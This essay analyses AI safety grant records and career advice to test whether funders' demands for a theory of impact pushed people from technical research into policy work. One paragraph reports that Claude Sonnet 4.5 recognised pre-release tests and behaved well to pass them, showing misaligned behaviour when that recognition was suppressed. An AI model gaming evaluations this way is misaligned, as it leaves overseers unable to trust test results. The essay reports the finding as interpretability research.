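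Muehlhauser's change of mind about subsidies illustrates how hard it is to check the impact of a policy. In 2022 he weakly favoured American subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they might bring advanced AI sooner, and he wrote that further analysis could change his mind again. Such subsidies have several large effects on the risk of catastrophe, some raising it and others lowering it, and Muehlhauser thought their sizes were hard to estimate. He changed his view because of new analyses, not because anyone had measured an effect on the risk.

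Technical researchers can test more of the steps in their theories. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer AI models. The team instead chooses proxy tasks, measurable problems where success should indicate progress toward making advanced AI safe.

The change followed a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people may be able to understand. The team spent much of 2024 improving them and judged progress mainly by how accurately a small number of those parts could reproduce the original activity. But it had trouble saying what a better score meant. It learned more by testing a plausible prediction, that classifiers built with these tools would work better on unfamiliar data. The experiment showed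 that this was mostly false.

Other results were more encouraging. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, they found misaligned behaviour about 8 percent of the time. In this case interpretability did something its supporters had long promised, and outsiders could see the figures from before and after.

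These checks cover only part of the path from technical research to lower risk. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's approach, supports the change but points out that researchers have no clear way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that the main thing the field lacks is evaluation criteria, and proposes judging interpretability by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside the field. A tool could pass that test without reducing the chance of a catastrophe, and no experiment can settle in advance whether it will. Technical work was easier to verify than policy work in both periods, but mostly in its early steps.

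The effect of demanding impact therefore depends on what the funder or adviser asks for. Working on policy after 2023 helps a person who needs only a plausible story of how their work will have impact, but a person who must show evidence for each step of that story is usually better off with a technical project that produces results quickly. Long-term basic research does badly under either demand because its uses are hard to foresee and its results take years.

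Ngo raised a similar worry in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He wrote that a focus on theories of change steers people away from important science, which often starts from curiosity, and that much of AI safety seemed to have settled for writing persuasive memos to politicians. This is close to the claim about policy careers, but he was describing a change in researchers' aims, and many of those researchers still did technical work. He suspected that effective altruism was one cause. Much of the field grew out of that movement, which aims to do as much good as possible. Other commenters disagreed with his diagnosis. They expected modest, practical measures to reduce the risk substantially, and one argued that most progress happens that way.

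## What do the grant records show?

Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety fell sharply between 2022 and 2024, as they might well have if the funder had moved money to policy because that work was easier to explain. But the grants more than tripled in 2025, after the funder hired more technical grantmakers and invited researchers to apply. Its staff blamed the low years on a shortage of people to assess technical proposals and on disappointing results from earlier grants.

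The share of the money that went to policy is uncertain in every year because nobody seems to have published yearly totals for the funder's policy grants. The best available figures come from several people who sorted the grants by different rules.

### How to sort the grants

Open Philanthropy's grants database uses the label "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" for both policy grants and technical ones, such as a $2.6 million grant for computing power at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone who wants to separate the two has to do it by hand. Some grants that affect who enters the field have a different label. A fellowship programme at the University of Chicago, for example, is under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a count based on the AI label would miss it.

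Many grants are hard to classify as technical or policy work. Open Philanthropy gave $1.9 million to the Center for AI Safety, which does research, field-building and advocacy. Open Philanthropy also gave about $265,000 to a project at Oxford's school of government on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft, which is a technical subject.

In a much larger example, the funder recommended $28.7 million over three years for the nonprofit FAR.AI in September 2025. According to the grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, the money is for a bigger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. The grant's title mentions only "AI Safety Research and Field-building", so someone who read just the title would probably count the whole grant as technical.

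Open Philanthropy classified its own grants once, in a footnote to a 2020 post by Muehlhauser. He listed 37 grants since 2015 that staff had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and guessed how much of each one supported governance work. The table counts the grants on his list from 2017 onward.

| Year | Over 90% governance | 35–90% governance | Under 35% governance |
|---|---|---|---|
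| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 |

The list leaves out grants with no governance aim, so these figures cannot show what share went to technical work. The last column includes money for 80,000 Hours' career advice, so it is not a count of technical grants either. Muehlhauser chose the cutoffs for convenience and wrote that the percentages played no official role in budgeting.

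The jump to 14 governance grants came more than two years before governments took a strong interest in AI, as the claim would predict. But Muehlhauser attributed the fluctuations in yearly governance spending to how much time staff could give it and especially to which opportunities they happened to find. His account is closer to the staffing explanation, applied to policy work.

### How one grant can change a year

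The number of grants is also a poor guide to the amount of money. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated January 2025), Stephen McAleese, who also made the staff counts, put Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at about $257,000 and its average at $1.67 million. The average is more than six times the median, so a small number of large grants must account for much of the total.

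The only governance grant that Muehlhauser listed for 2019 was $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. McAleese cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety worldwide that year. The CSET grant alone was larger, so 80,000 Hours must have spread it over several years or left it out.

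Suppose the estimate left it out and contained no other governance money. Then:

- without the CSET grant, governance received none of the 2019 total;
- with one year's portion of the grant, $11 million, governance received 22 percent of $51 million;
- with the whole grant, governance received 58 percent of $95 million.

If the $40 million already included part of the grant, the last two shares would be somewhat higher. A chart that counted each grant in full in the year it was awarded would show governance rising sharply in 2019 and probably falling back in 2020, even though the grant was for five years of work.

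Totals for technical grants have the same problem. McAleese says the funder's yearly figures vary so much because it often makes large multi-year grants, such as the $11 million over five years it gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, in 2021. A real change in a funder's preferences should therefore show up over several years and many grants.

### The fall in technical grants

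Thomas Barnes (2024) sorted the more recent grants in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. He downloaded the funder's list, kept the grants labelled as AI risk, and marked each one as policy or non-policy. He gave every non-policy grant a subject, such as interpretability or evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves). Barnes spent a few hours on this, usually classified grants by name alone, and warned that there were definitely errors.

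He found that Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical grants in 2024 by October, and that 68 percent of the money was for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding those grants, technical funding had fallen every year since 2022. The next table compares his figures with the totals the funder later published.

| Year | Technical grants | Source and rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million, without evaluations | Barnes: AI grants he did not mark as policy, sorted mostly by name |
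| 2023 | $43.4 million, without evaluations | Barnes: same rule |
| 2024 | $10.8 million, without evaluations | Barnes: same rule, projected to the end of the year |
| 2024 | $46 million, with evaluations | Coefficient Giving: its own total for technical AI safety |
| 2025 | $157 million, with evaluations | Coefficient Giving: same |

Barnes's figures imply a fall of 83 percent between 2022 and 2024. The true fall was probably smaller, because he seems to have missed a lot of money in 2024. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, later put that year's commitments to technical research at roughly $50 million. Berger (2025) also explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that outsiders would get a lower number partly because the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the budget.

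A rough calculation accounts for most of the gap. If grants had continued at the pace Barnes assumed, his $28 million would have become about $34 million by the end of December. Other donors supplied about 15 percent of what the whole organisation raised or directed in 2024, and the same share of technical safety money would add about $7 million, for a total of $41 million. A few large grants late in the year could explain the rest.

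Berger's account also changes the estimated split within technical work. He wrote that the technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Barnes's figures imply a similar amount for evaluations over the full year, so most of the money missing from his figures must have gone to other kinds of technical research. Evaluations probably made up a little over half of the 2024 total rather than two-thirds.

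Subtracting $25 million from the official $46 million leaves about $21 million for everything else, twice what Barnes projected. That is a fall of 66 percent from 2022 and 52 percent from 2023, which may be a fairer baseline because 2022 was the peak. Both percentages are rough because they compare Barnes's totals for the earlier years with the funder's total for 2024. Barnes counted field-building and forecasting as non-policy, and the funder may not have counted all of that as technical.

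Whether forecasting counts as technical work can noticeably change the totals. McAleese lists a $6.9 million grant in April 2023 to Epoch AI, a forecasting group whose staff he counted as non-technical. If Barnes counted that grant as technical, reclassifying it would lower his technical total for 2023 by 16 percent.

Even so, these corrections are too small to remove the decline. The funder cut its money for technical research other than evaluations by at least half within two years, and Campos and Schiff describe a rapid increase in its policy grants over roughly the same period. Policy's share of the funder's AI money therefore probably rose between 2022 and 2024, as the third step of the claim requires, though the figures don't show why.

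### Why evaluations blur the split

People who build evaluations do technical work. They write tasks, run models on them and analyse the results. Open Philanthropy's listings include a grant of about $1.05 million for tests of how well AI agents can speed up AI research, and $130,000 to the Swiss university ETH Zürich for a benchmark of whether agents can design attacks that get past published defences.

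However, the theory of impact for this work often depends on policy, because a test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result. Berger wrote that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or creating pandemics.

The funder's own strategy does not classify evaluations as either technical or governance work. Berger and Oehlsen divide its AI work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. They place evaluations under visibility, which is meant to help companies, civil society and governments make better decisions. Safeguards include both technical methods and policy, and capacity covers training and institutions. A grantmaker using these categories does not need to decide whether a benchmark is technical or governance work.

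The split between technical and governance spending depends heavily on how evaluations are classified. The funder spent $46 million on technical work in 2024 if evaluations are included, but only $21 million if the $25 million for benchmarks is counted as governance.

Demands for impact may still have contributed to the growth of evaluations, since a funder who wanted a clear case for impact would have had reason to prefer research on testing to interpretability. But the grantees mostly remained technical researchers, so this would be a shift within technical work rather than a move into policy careers. Much of the growth also came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks, which Barnes found was related to most of the evaluation grants. Researchers were therefore applying for work that the funder had already chosen.

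Barnes himself was not convinced that evaluations would have much impact. He worried that they would help people understand very well how and when dangerous systems emerge, but would not stop anyone from building them or lead to any action once they existed. He wanted more grants for work that directly makes AI systems safe.

### Too few grantmakers

Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a different explanation for the low spending. A critic had complained that the funder gave surprisingly little support to technical work, and guessed that it had perhaps one full-time technical grantmaker. Favaloro replied, agreeing that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical grants for the past year or two. He attributed the shortage partly to the difficulty of hiring technical grantmakers.

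The critic's guess was about right. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on technical safety. According to Berger, she decided in 2024 to spend more of her time tracking AI progress, and a search for a senior outside expert failed. Favaloro took over the technical grants late that year.

But Cotra also said in 2023 that the governance and field-building teams were quite understaffed, which would reduce policy grants too. Staff shortages can therefore explain a shift toward policy only if they were worse on the technical side. Having a single technical grantmaker suggests that they were, but staff numbers for each team in each year would be better evidence.

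As a second reason, Favaloro said that staff had looked for technical grants they were missing and were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If that was right, more grantmakers alone would not have raised spending much.

Berger gave a reason closer to the claim. He wrote that the funder had failed to expand technical grants earlier both because hiring was difficult and because it was disappointed with the returns on its past technical spending. So judgements about impact did play a part. But those judgements were about grants the funder had already made, and Berger did not mention applicants who struggled to explain their plans. The funder's disappointment could have hurt researchers with a clear theory of impact as much as those with a vague one.

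He also thought the judgement had been a mistake. In his view, the funder had spent too slowly and had taken too long to notice that better AI models were making technical research more useful.

### What happened in 2025

The recovery helps test these explanations. If a shortage of grantmakers was holding technical work back, spending on it should have risen once the funder hired more. If good projects were scarce, new staff would have struggled to find enough to fund. If the claim is right, technical work should have kept losing ground for as long as the funder demanded a theory of impact and researchers found it hard to give one.

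Favaloro's new team published a call for technical proposals early in 2025. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend roughly $40 million through the call over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It would consider grants of many sizes, including quick payments for access to AI models.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The increase of $111 million was almost three times the planned $40 million, but some of the money may have been granted separately from the call, since the total covers all the funder's technical safety giving.

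This counts against the idea that good projects were scarce, at least by 2025. Good projects may have been scarcer a year earlier. Coefficient Giving writes that improvements in AI had made safety experiments more practical, and that by early 2025 the main obstacles were funding and talent rather than a lack of useful research approaches. The call itself may also have produced projects, since few researchers will write a detailed proposal before they know someone wants to read it.

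Spending recovered soon after the funder hired grantmakers, which fits the staffing explanation better. But at the same time, the funder became more optimistic about technical research, published the list of subjects it wanted to support, and changed its approval process so that the team could move faster. Its total giving also rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, though technical safety's share of the total grew from roughly 7 percent to about 15 percent.

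The recovery does not rule out the claim entirely. The call listed research areas that the funder and its advisers already believed would improve people's understanding and control of AI. Applicants working in those areas had less to explain, because the funder had supplied part of the theory of impact. Technical researchers may therefore have done well in 2025 because less was demanded of them. But policy applicants had received similar help in 2024, when the governance team launched its own first call for proposals, covering six subject areas. How strictly staff judged individual policy applications is a separate question.

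Berger's view of policy in early 2025 fits less well with a steady preference for policy work. He described progress on policy in 2024 as disappointing and technical research as increasingly fruitful. One example he gave of the disappointment was a California bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and made developers assess the risks of their systems before release. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The funder was comparing the two kinds of work, so it could move money in either direction as its expectations changed, and in 2025 it moved a great deal into technical work.

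Policy funding may have grown as well. The *Bulletin*'s estimate of $400 million in public grants for 2025 is the closest thing to a total, and it would put the technical share at 39 percent. If the technical figure includes the whole FAR.AI grant, leaving that grant out of both the technical figure and the total lowers the share to 35 percent. The $243 million in non-technical grants includes general field-building, such as fellowships and courses, so not all of it is for governance.

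The two totals may also cover different grants. The *Bulletin* counts 226 public grants, while Coefficient Giving counts more than 200 for technical safety alone. If those were all among the 226, the other grants, fewer than 26, would have to average more than $9 million each. That is possible but unlikely, so the 39 percent figure is only a rough guide.

Forecasts for 2026 differ. The *Bulletin* roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving will provide $1 billion for AI safety. The funder warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically, partly because grantmakers' time was still scarce and some teams would use it to create new organisations that could absorb more money later. The shortage Favaloro described had therefore eased but not ended. Neither forecast separates technical work from policy.

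### Other funders

Researchers who did not get funding from Open Philanthropy could apply elsewhere. McAleese lists $10 million in technical grants that OpenAI announced in December 2023, and $20 million for safety research from the US National Science Foundation over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of that $20 million. Technical funding across the field may therefore have fallen less than Open Philanthropy's own grants did.

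The FTX Future Fund stopped being a source of money because the cryptocurrency exchange it depended on went bankrupt in November 2022, which had nothing to do with anyone's theory of impact. McAleese estimates that the fund had promised about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August that year. It had supported technical work such as alignment theory at Cornell University, and some grantees may never have received their money.

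Most other funders do not publish a split between technical and policy grants, but some fund almost entirely one or the other. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with partners that include Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation. The project has announced its first 60 grants and £27 million in total support, all for research on keeping AI systems under human control and in line with what people intend. So government interest in AI brought new money for technical research as well as new jobs in policy.

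Like Open Philanthropy, the AI Safety Fund has paid for technical projects, including testing. Leading AI developers and philanthropists set up the fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects that evaluate whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks or other tasks that could cause large-scale harm.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund leans more toward policy. It gave about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025, and its main donor, the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, publishes his priorities. According to the *Bulletin*, they include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches, along with some technical work such as controls built into hardware. These published priorities give applicants a reason to propose policy work regardless of how easy it is to explain.

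## Did funders ask less of people who proposed policy work?

If funders' demands for a theory of impact favoured policy, policy applicants should have met those demands more easily than technical applicants of similar ability. The best evidence comes from two public disputes in which people who wanted to influence policy complained that funders asked more of them than of others, and the funder in the first dispute agreed.

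Both disputes are mainly about advocacy. The same funders were much more willing to pay for policy research, so how hard it was to get money depended on whether the applicant planned to do advocacy or research.

### A complaint about the Long-Term Future Fund

In August 2022, an applicant named Sam published *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*. He argued that the fund invited applications for policy work but almost never paid for attempts to influence policy, especially by new projects. The only such grant in its public reports was one he had received in 2019. When he asked, the fund told him it had made at least one more.

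Sam knew of five policy applications the fund had rejected. Three came from groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, one from a person at an established think tank, and one from a group planning a mass campaign. All of them looked competent to him, and one later got funding elsewhere.

Five rejections are weak evidence of a higher bar, because the fund rejected most applications of every kind. Asya Bergal, who chaired it, later reported that it approved 34 of 211 applications in 2020 and 263 of 878 in the year to March 2023. If each of the five had an average chance of approval, the chance that all five would be rejected was about 42 percent at the 2020 rate and 17 percent at the later rate.

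The feedback that applicants reported is more informative. The fund told some of them that it saw serious risks but could not say what they were. It told others that an anonymous person had vetoed the grant. One stated worry was that a successful project might be hard to shut down if the fund changed its mind.

Sam also described an hour of questions about why anyone should do policy work and whether it was all a waste of time. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who had questioned him, called this a strawman. Habryka said he had asked how the project would overcome obstacles that people in policy often report. He often asked alignment researchers the same kind of question, because he thought their field had not made much progress either. Sam then edited his post to say that the questioning was perhaps not a problem.

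But Habryka treated the two fields somewhat differently. He thought some alignment research was more likely to work, and that a bad alignment project would do less harm than a bad attempt to influence policy. He therefore framed his questions to alignment researchers more optimistically, and he could supply more of the reasoning himself. So, contrary to the claim, he may have asked more of policy applicants, who would have had to provide a theory of impact alone when a technical applicant might have had his help.

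Habryka was probably not typical of the fund. He called himself its most sceptical manager on policy, and Bergal said he had been the main evaluator for almost none of its policy applications. She had assigned him to Sam's application because she expected the two to have a frank and useful discussion.

### Why the fund set a higher bar

In her reply to Sam's post, Bergal distinguished policy research from projects that deal with policymakers. The fund regularly paid for policy research, including work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and by PhD students. She defended setting a much higher bar for projects that deal with policymakers. She could think of three grants for such projects in the past year, two of them for new projects.

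She gave several ways such a project could do harm:

- It could push for a harmful policy.
- It could make an important issue partisan.
- It could leave policymakers with the impression that people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic or incompetent.
- It could "take up the space", so that later groups felt they had to work through it.

She also doubted that the projects would do much good if they succeeded. Many of the applicants the fund had rejected wanted to work on AI policy, and she thought the field did not have very good concrete requests to make of policymakers. Muehlhauser had reported the same difficulty at Open Philanthropy. So in 2022, asking about impact hurt these applicants, because she did not find the answers convincing.

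Muehlhauser said in the discussion that he broadly disagreed with Sam and broadly agreed with Bergal. His support suggests that her view was not unusual among funders, but he was not fully independent of her. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, later acknowledged that the fund and Open Philanthropy had historically shared staff, and Bergal worked for both.

One commenter, who knew something about how at least three grantmakers made decisions, thought they exaggerated the risks of policy work. The commenter argued that a harmful policy rarely becomes law, because it needs the support of many groups with different interests, and that the cause had not become partisan even though Carrick Flynn, whose 2017 post had called for disentanglement research, had just run for Congress as a Democrat with support from large donors. The commenter also complained that funders almost never considered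 the risk of doing nothing and leaving policymakers to listen to someone else.

Bergal accepted that the first two harms were very unlikely for most grants. She was less persuaded about bad impressions, since even an unsuccessful advocate can take up a policymaker's attention. But she disagreed mainly about the benefits, because none of the rejected projects she remembered had seemed likely to do a great deal of good.

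Sam answered that there were plenty of things to ask for. He cited a database of more than 250 policy proposals for reducing existential risks, and said he had never run out of low-risk requests to make on AI in two years of policy work. But he also thought AI policy in the UK had very little chance of reducing the risk from AI, and he had more confidence in technical research. None of the rejected projects he knew of focused on AI, so his evidence shows more about the fund's attitude to policy in general than about AI governance, though Bergal's reply covers both.

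The way the fund consulted experts may have raised the bar further. Sam worried that if several outside experts could each veto a project, and they disagreed about which projects were good, almost nothing would pass. A fund manager replied that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts, but conceded that it might consult more of them on policy grants than on others, and that it would probably turn down a policy project if the expert was negative. Another commenter pointed out that all four managers listed on the fund's website had computer science degrees and none had worked in policy. The list was out of date, as the fund had recently added a manager with experience in federal agencies, think tanks and political campaigns.

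### What became of the fund

The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's departing lead cited legal difficulties as one reason for leaving. The lead said that some of the most exciting grants, including some for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, had created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Over time, the lead began to avoid considering grants that would cause the charity trouble. Policy applicants could therefore lose out no matter how good their theory of impact was.

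EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which launched in August 2026 according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. The new fund has full-time staff and about $1 million to start with, and it focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. It expects most grants to be below $150,000. Work close to policy is still eligible, and *Closing the LTFF* mentions efforts to reduce the legal friction.

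Most of the old fund's remaining money, about $2.8 million, is for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Much of it will go through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka, a manager who was sceptical of policy work, started and now runs. The platform faces fewer legal limits on funding policy work because it can support 501(c)(4) organisations, American nonprofits that may lobby much more than ordinary charities but whose donors get no tax deduction.

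### The Center for AI Policy

The second dispute began after funders had plenty of concrete policies to consider. The Center for AI Policy was a Washington advocacy group that wanted Congress to require licences and independent audits for the most powerful AI systems. It drafted model laws, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and persuaded three offices to accept its edits to their draft bills. It shut down in 2025 because it could not raise enough money.

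The group's theory of impact was easy to state, which was to write a strong safety law and persuade Congress to pass it. Bergal had found this sort of concrete request missing in 2022. If funders mainly rewarded applicants who could explain how their work would reduce risk, the group should have been a strong candidate for funding.

Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, blamed the closure largely on funders' preference for research. In a seven-post series in 2025, he estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought the ratio should be reversed, because it takes many people to turn good ideas into bills and win support for them. He listed 11 policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted in detail.

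McAleese's worldwide staff count shows a similar pattern, with 384 FTEs at research and governance organisations and 79 at advocacy groups, a ratio of nearly five to one. The true ratio of researchers to advocates is probably lower, since the broad governance category includes people who don't do research.

To explain the imbalance, Green-Lowe looked at the careers of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures. He found one clear expert in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with minor political experience as 15 percent of an expert each, which made the total 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5. A similar calculation for people with research backgrounds gave 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19, or almost four researchers for every advocacy expert.

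The exact ratio means little, because it would be 15 to 1 without the partial cases, and the borderline group includes jobs that Longview had not yet filled. But under either count, few of these grantmakers had much experience in political advocacy.

It is harder to show that the grantmakers' backgrounds caused their decisions. People who have done research may find research proposals easier to judge, as Green-Lowe suggests. But a funder that already thought research was more valuable would also hire researchers to choose the grants. Green-Lowe admitted that he could not read grantmakers' minds, and he reached his explanation partly by arguing that there was no good reason to prefer research.

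### Did funders have criteria?

Green-Lowe also complained that funders used no formal criteria. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants earned points for specific results, such as enrolling clients in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar criteria. He still did not know how many bills Open Philanthropy expected a group to edit for $2 million, or how many meetings it expected the group to have held.

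The rejections he published were vague. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but did not think the group's lobbying record was strong enough. It also cited an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, partly because donors are scarce when their gifts aren't tax-deductible. Longview wrote that it had found more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter.

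Green-Lowe overstated the point, though. As he acknowledged, Open Philanthropy published its criteria for governance grants, including a theory of change, a track record, good judgement, awareness of risks and cost-effectiveness. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a published threshold, which later rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. But the fund does not seem to have said what would earn a high score, and Open Philanthropy did not say how much weight it gave each criterion.

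Open Philanthropy demanded impact by requiring a theory of change, but that was only one of several requirements on its list. When it rejected the group, it doubted that the group was good enough at lobbying to make a sufficient difference, and did not call the group's theory unclear. An advocacy applicant could therefore explain clearly how a law would reduce risk and still be rejected because the funder did not trust the applicant to get it passed.

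Green-Lowe thought funders asked less of policy researchers than of advocates. He argued that nobody could say who was supposed to read a typical AI governance paper, what those readers would do differently afterwards, or how that would reduce the risk. But he saw the decisions on his own group's applications, not the reviews of researchers' proposals, so he could not compare the two directly.

Green-Lowe sent drafts of his criticisms to all five funders. Several people corrected factual errors, but he was not satisfied with their answers to his main points. One grantmaker warned that applicants would game numerical targets, for example by arranging hundreds of meetings with staffers who had little influence. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund had formal criteria, and he responded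 by pointing to several foundations that did.

Another manager there had once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe, they would prevent. He later concluded that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. A funder who relies on such judgement may care a great deal about impact and still give an applicant's reputation as much weight as a well-written theory of change.

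One reader of the series offered the simpler explanation that the most valuable work was increasingly political, while funders in effective altruism preferred to stay politically neutral.

### The group's own mistakes

A former staff member wrote a postmortem that put more of the blame on the group itself. The group had hired too quickly, put people in roles that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about what it should do, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people familiar with the funding told the former staffer that such problems explained the group's difficulties better than any general opposition to advocacy.

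The former staffer at first believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but came to think that most would support it and had set their standards too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the Center for AI Policy and several other advocacy groups. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group in Washington. One group's failure therefore does not show that all advocacy groups would fail.

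Even so, advocacy seems to have received little money. The postmortem put its share of AI safety funding at less than 3 percent, and someone who knew the field gave a best guess of 2.5 percent. That would be $20 million a year if the total were $800 million, which is also a guess. The total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, which would put advocacy funding between $10 million and $50 million. The estimate covers only direct advocacy, and it is rough because many political grants never become public.

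The postmortem also conceded that nobody really knew how much the group had achieved. The group could count meetings and accepted edits, but it couldn't tell whether any of them had reduced the risk. This would have made it hard to satisfy a funder who wanted results rather than a plan.

### What funders could not support

Some policy work had trouble getting money for reasons unrelated to the applicant's performance. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser tried in November 2024 to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grants. He wrote that the funder had limited money, staff and knowledge, and turned down most of the opportunities it found. He added that it often turned down work it considered good because another funder was better placed to support it.

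Open Philanthropy recommended grants for Good Ventures, its main donor, and more than 20 other donors to fund. Each donor had its own preferences and restrictions. Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre policy advocacy. Muehlhauser also thought local donors were more suitable for some policy groups outside the United States.

He did not think these limits left good conservative projects without money. His team regularly recommended such projects to other donors, who had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available. After years of searching, the team had found only a few that met its standard.

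Habryka disagreed. He thought Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that other donors rejected most of the projects it sent them. He thought people who might have started conservative policy groups would notice this and do something else, leaving few good applications for Muehlhauser to find. Muehlhauser said the 95 percent figure was wrong, including for his own governance team. Neither of them published how many projects other donors had turned down.

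Tax law also made it harder for advocacy groups to raise money. According to the postmortem, many foundations and workplace giving schemes cannot donate to a 501(c)(4), and an ordinary charity that gives too much to such groups may lose its own tax status. Researchers at universities and think tanks do not usually face this problem. So even a funder who valued research and lobbying equally would have found research easier to support.

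Muehlhauser's summary of the programme's priorities fits this pattern. Open Philanthropy was uncertain about the size of the risks and how to reduce them, so it had spent most of its money on developing talent and basic knowledge rather than on advocacy for specific measures. Technical researchers could get this money too, so the preference did not automatically favour policy work.

### Which policy applicants did well?

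Policy researchers and people training for policy careers could win support from these funders with a modest theory of impact, such as understanding a problem better or preparing to advise the government later. The worst likely result was some wasted money. New groups that planned to lobby had a much harder time because they needed experienced staff and a convincing record, and their work could harm other people in the field.

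This pattern could have pushed someone interested in policy toward a think tank or a training programme and away from an advocacy group. It does not show that funders pushed people out of technical work. In the one direct comparison here, Habryka asked slightly less of alignment researchers than of people who wanted to influence policy. He and Bergal didn't say whether they asked less of policy researchers than of technical researchers.

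Public disputes are also a biased sample of funders' decisions. People who get a grant have little reason to write at length about how the funder assessed them, while an advocate whose group has just closed has a reason to complain and practice at arguing in public. Other rejected applicants may stay quiet because they hope to apply again. Bergal herself thought people were especially wary of criticising funders in public.

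Habryka said that almost all the policy applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund asked it not to publish anything about their grants, because publicity usually harms such projects. The fund therefore often referred the good ones to private donors, whose grants would not appear in its records. Sam's count from the public reports would have missed those grants, so policy applicants probably did somewhat better than either dispute suggests.

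## What did career advisers recommend, and what reasons did they give?

80,000 Hours has encouraged people to work on AI policy since at least 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT was released. At first, its main reason was that few people were working on it. In August 2024 it ranked AI governance above technical research and gave nine reasons, none of which was that policy work is easier to justify. Muehlhauser recommended policy careers in 2021 because it was so unclear which policies would help.

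Advisers therefore did push people toward policy, including people with technical skills. But they rarely gave the reason that the claim requires.

### Early advice

Miles Brundage, a researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote 80,000 Hours' 2017 advice on policy. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, he called policy just as important as technical safety research and relatively more neglected, because the number of technical researchers had grown dramatically in the previous few years. Wiblin (2017) introduced the guide to podcast listeners that June in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*.

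Brundage distinguished between problems that already existed, such as liability for driverless cars, and long-term problems that much more advanced AI might cause. He noted that people who work on existing problems can be more sure that the problem is real and that they are helping. He still recommended working on the long-term problems, because the stakes were larger and he estimated that less than 10 percent of AI policy work dealt with them.

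He also preferred research to advocacy, because there were few good proposals to promote and he expected that implementing long-term policies wouldn't become especially critical for years. He warned that careless work could do harm. For example, describing advanced AI as a way to get ahead of rival countries, without saying enough about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely.

Brundage did encourage people to move from AI research into policy. He called this path particularly exciting because few people in policy had a strong technical background. He thought that someone with that background might sometimes influence the field more through policy than through individual technical projects. Because his argument was about scarce skills, it would have applied even if the case for policy work had been very hard to explain.

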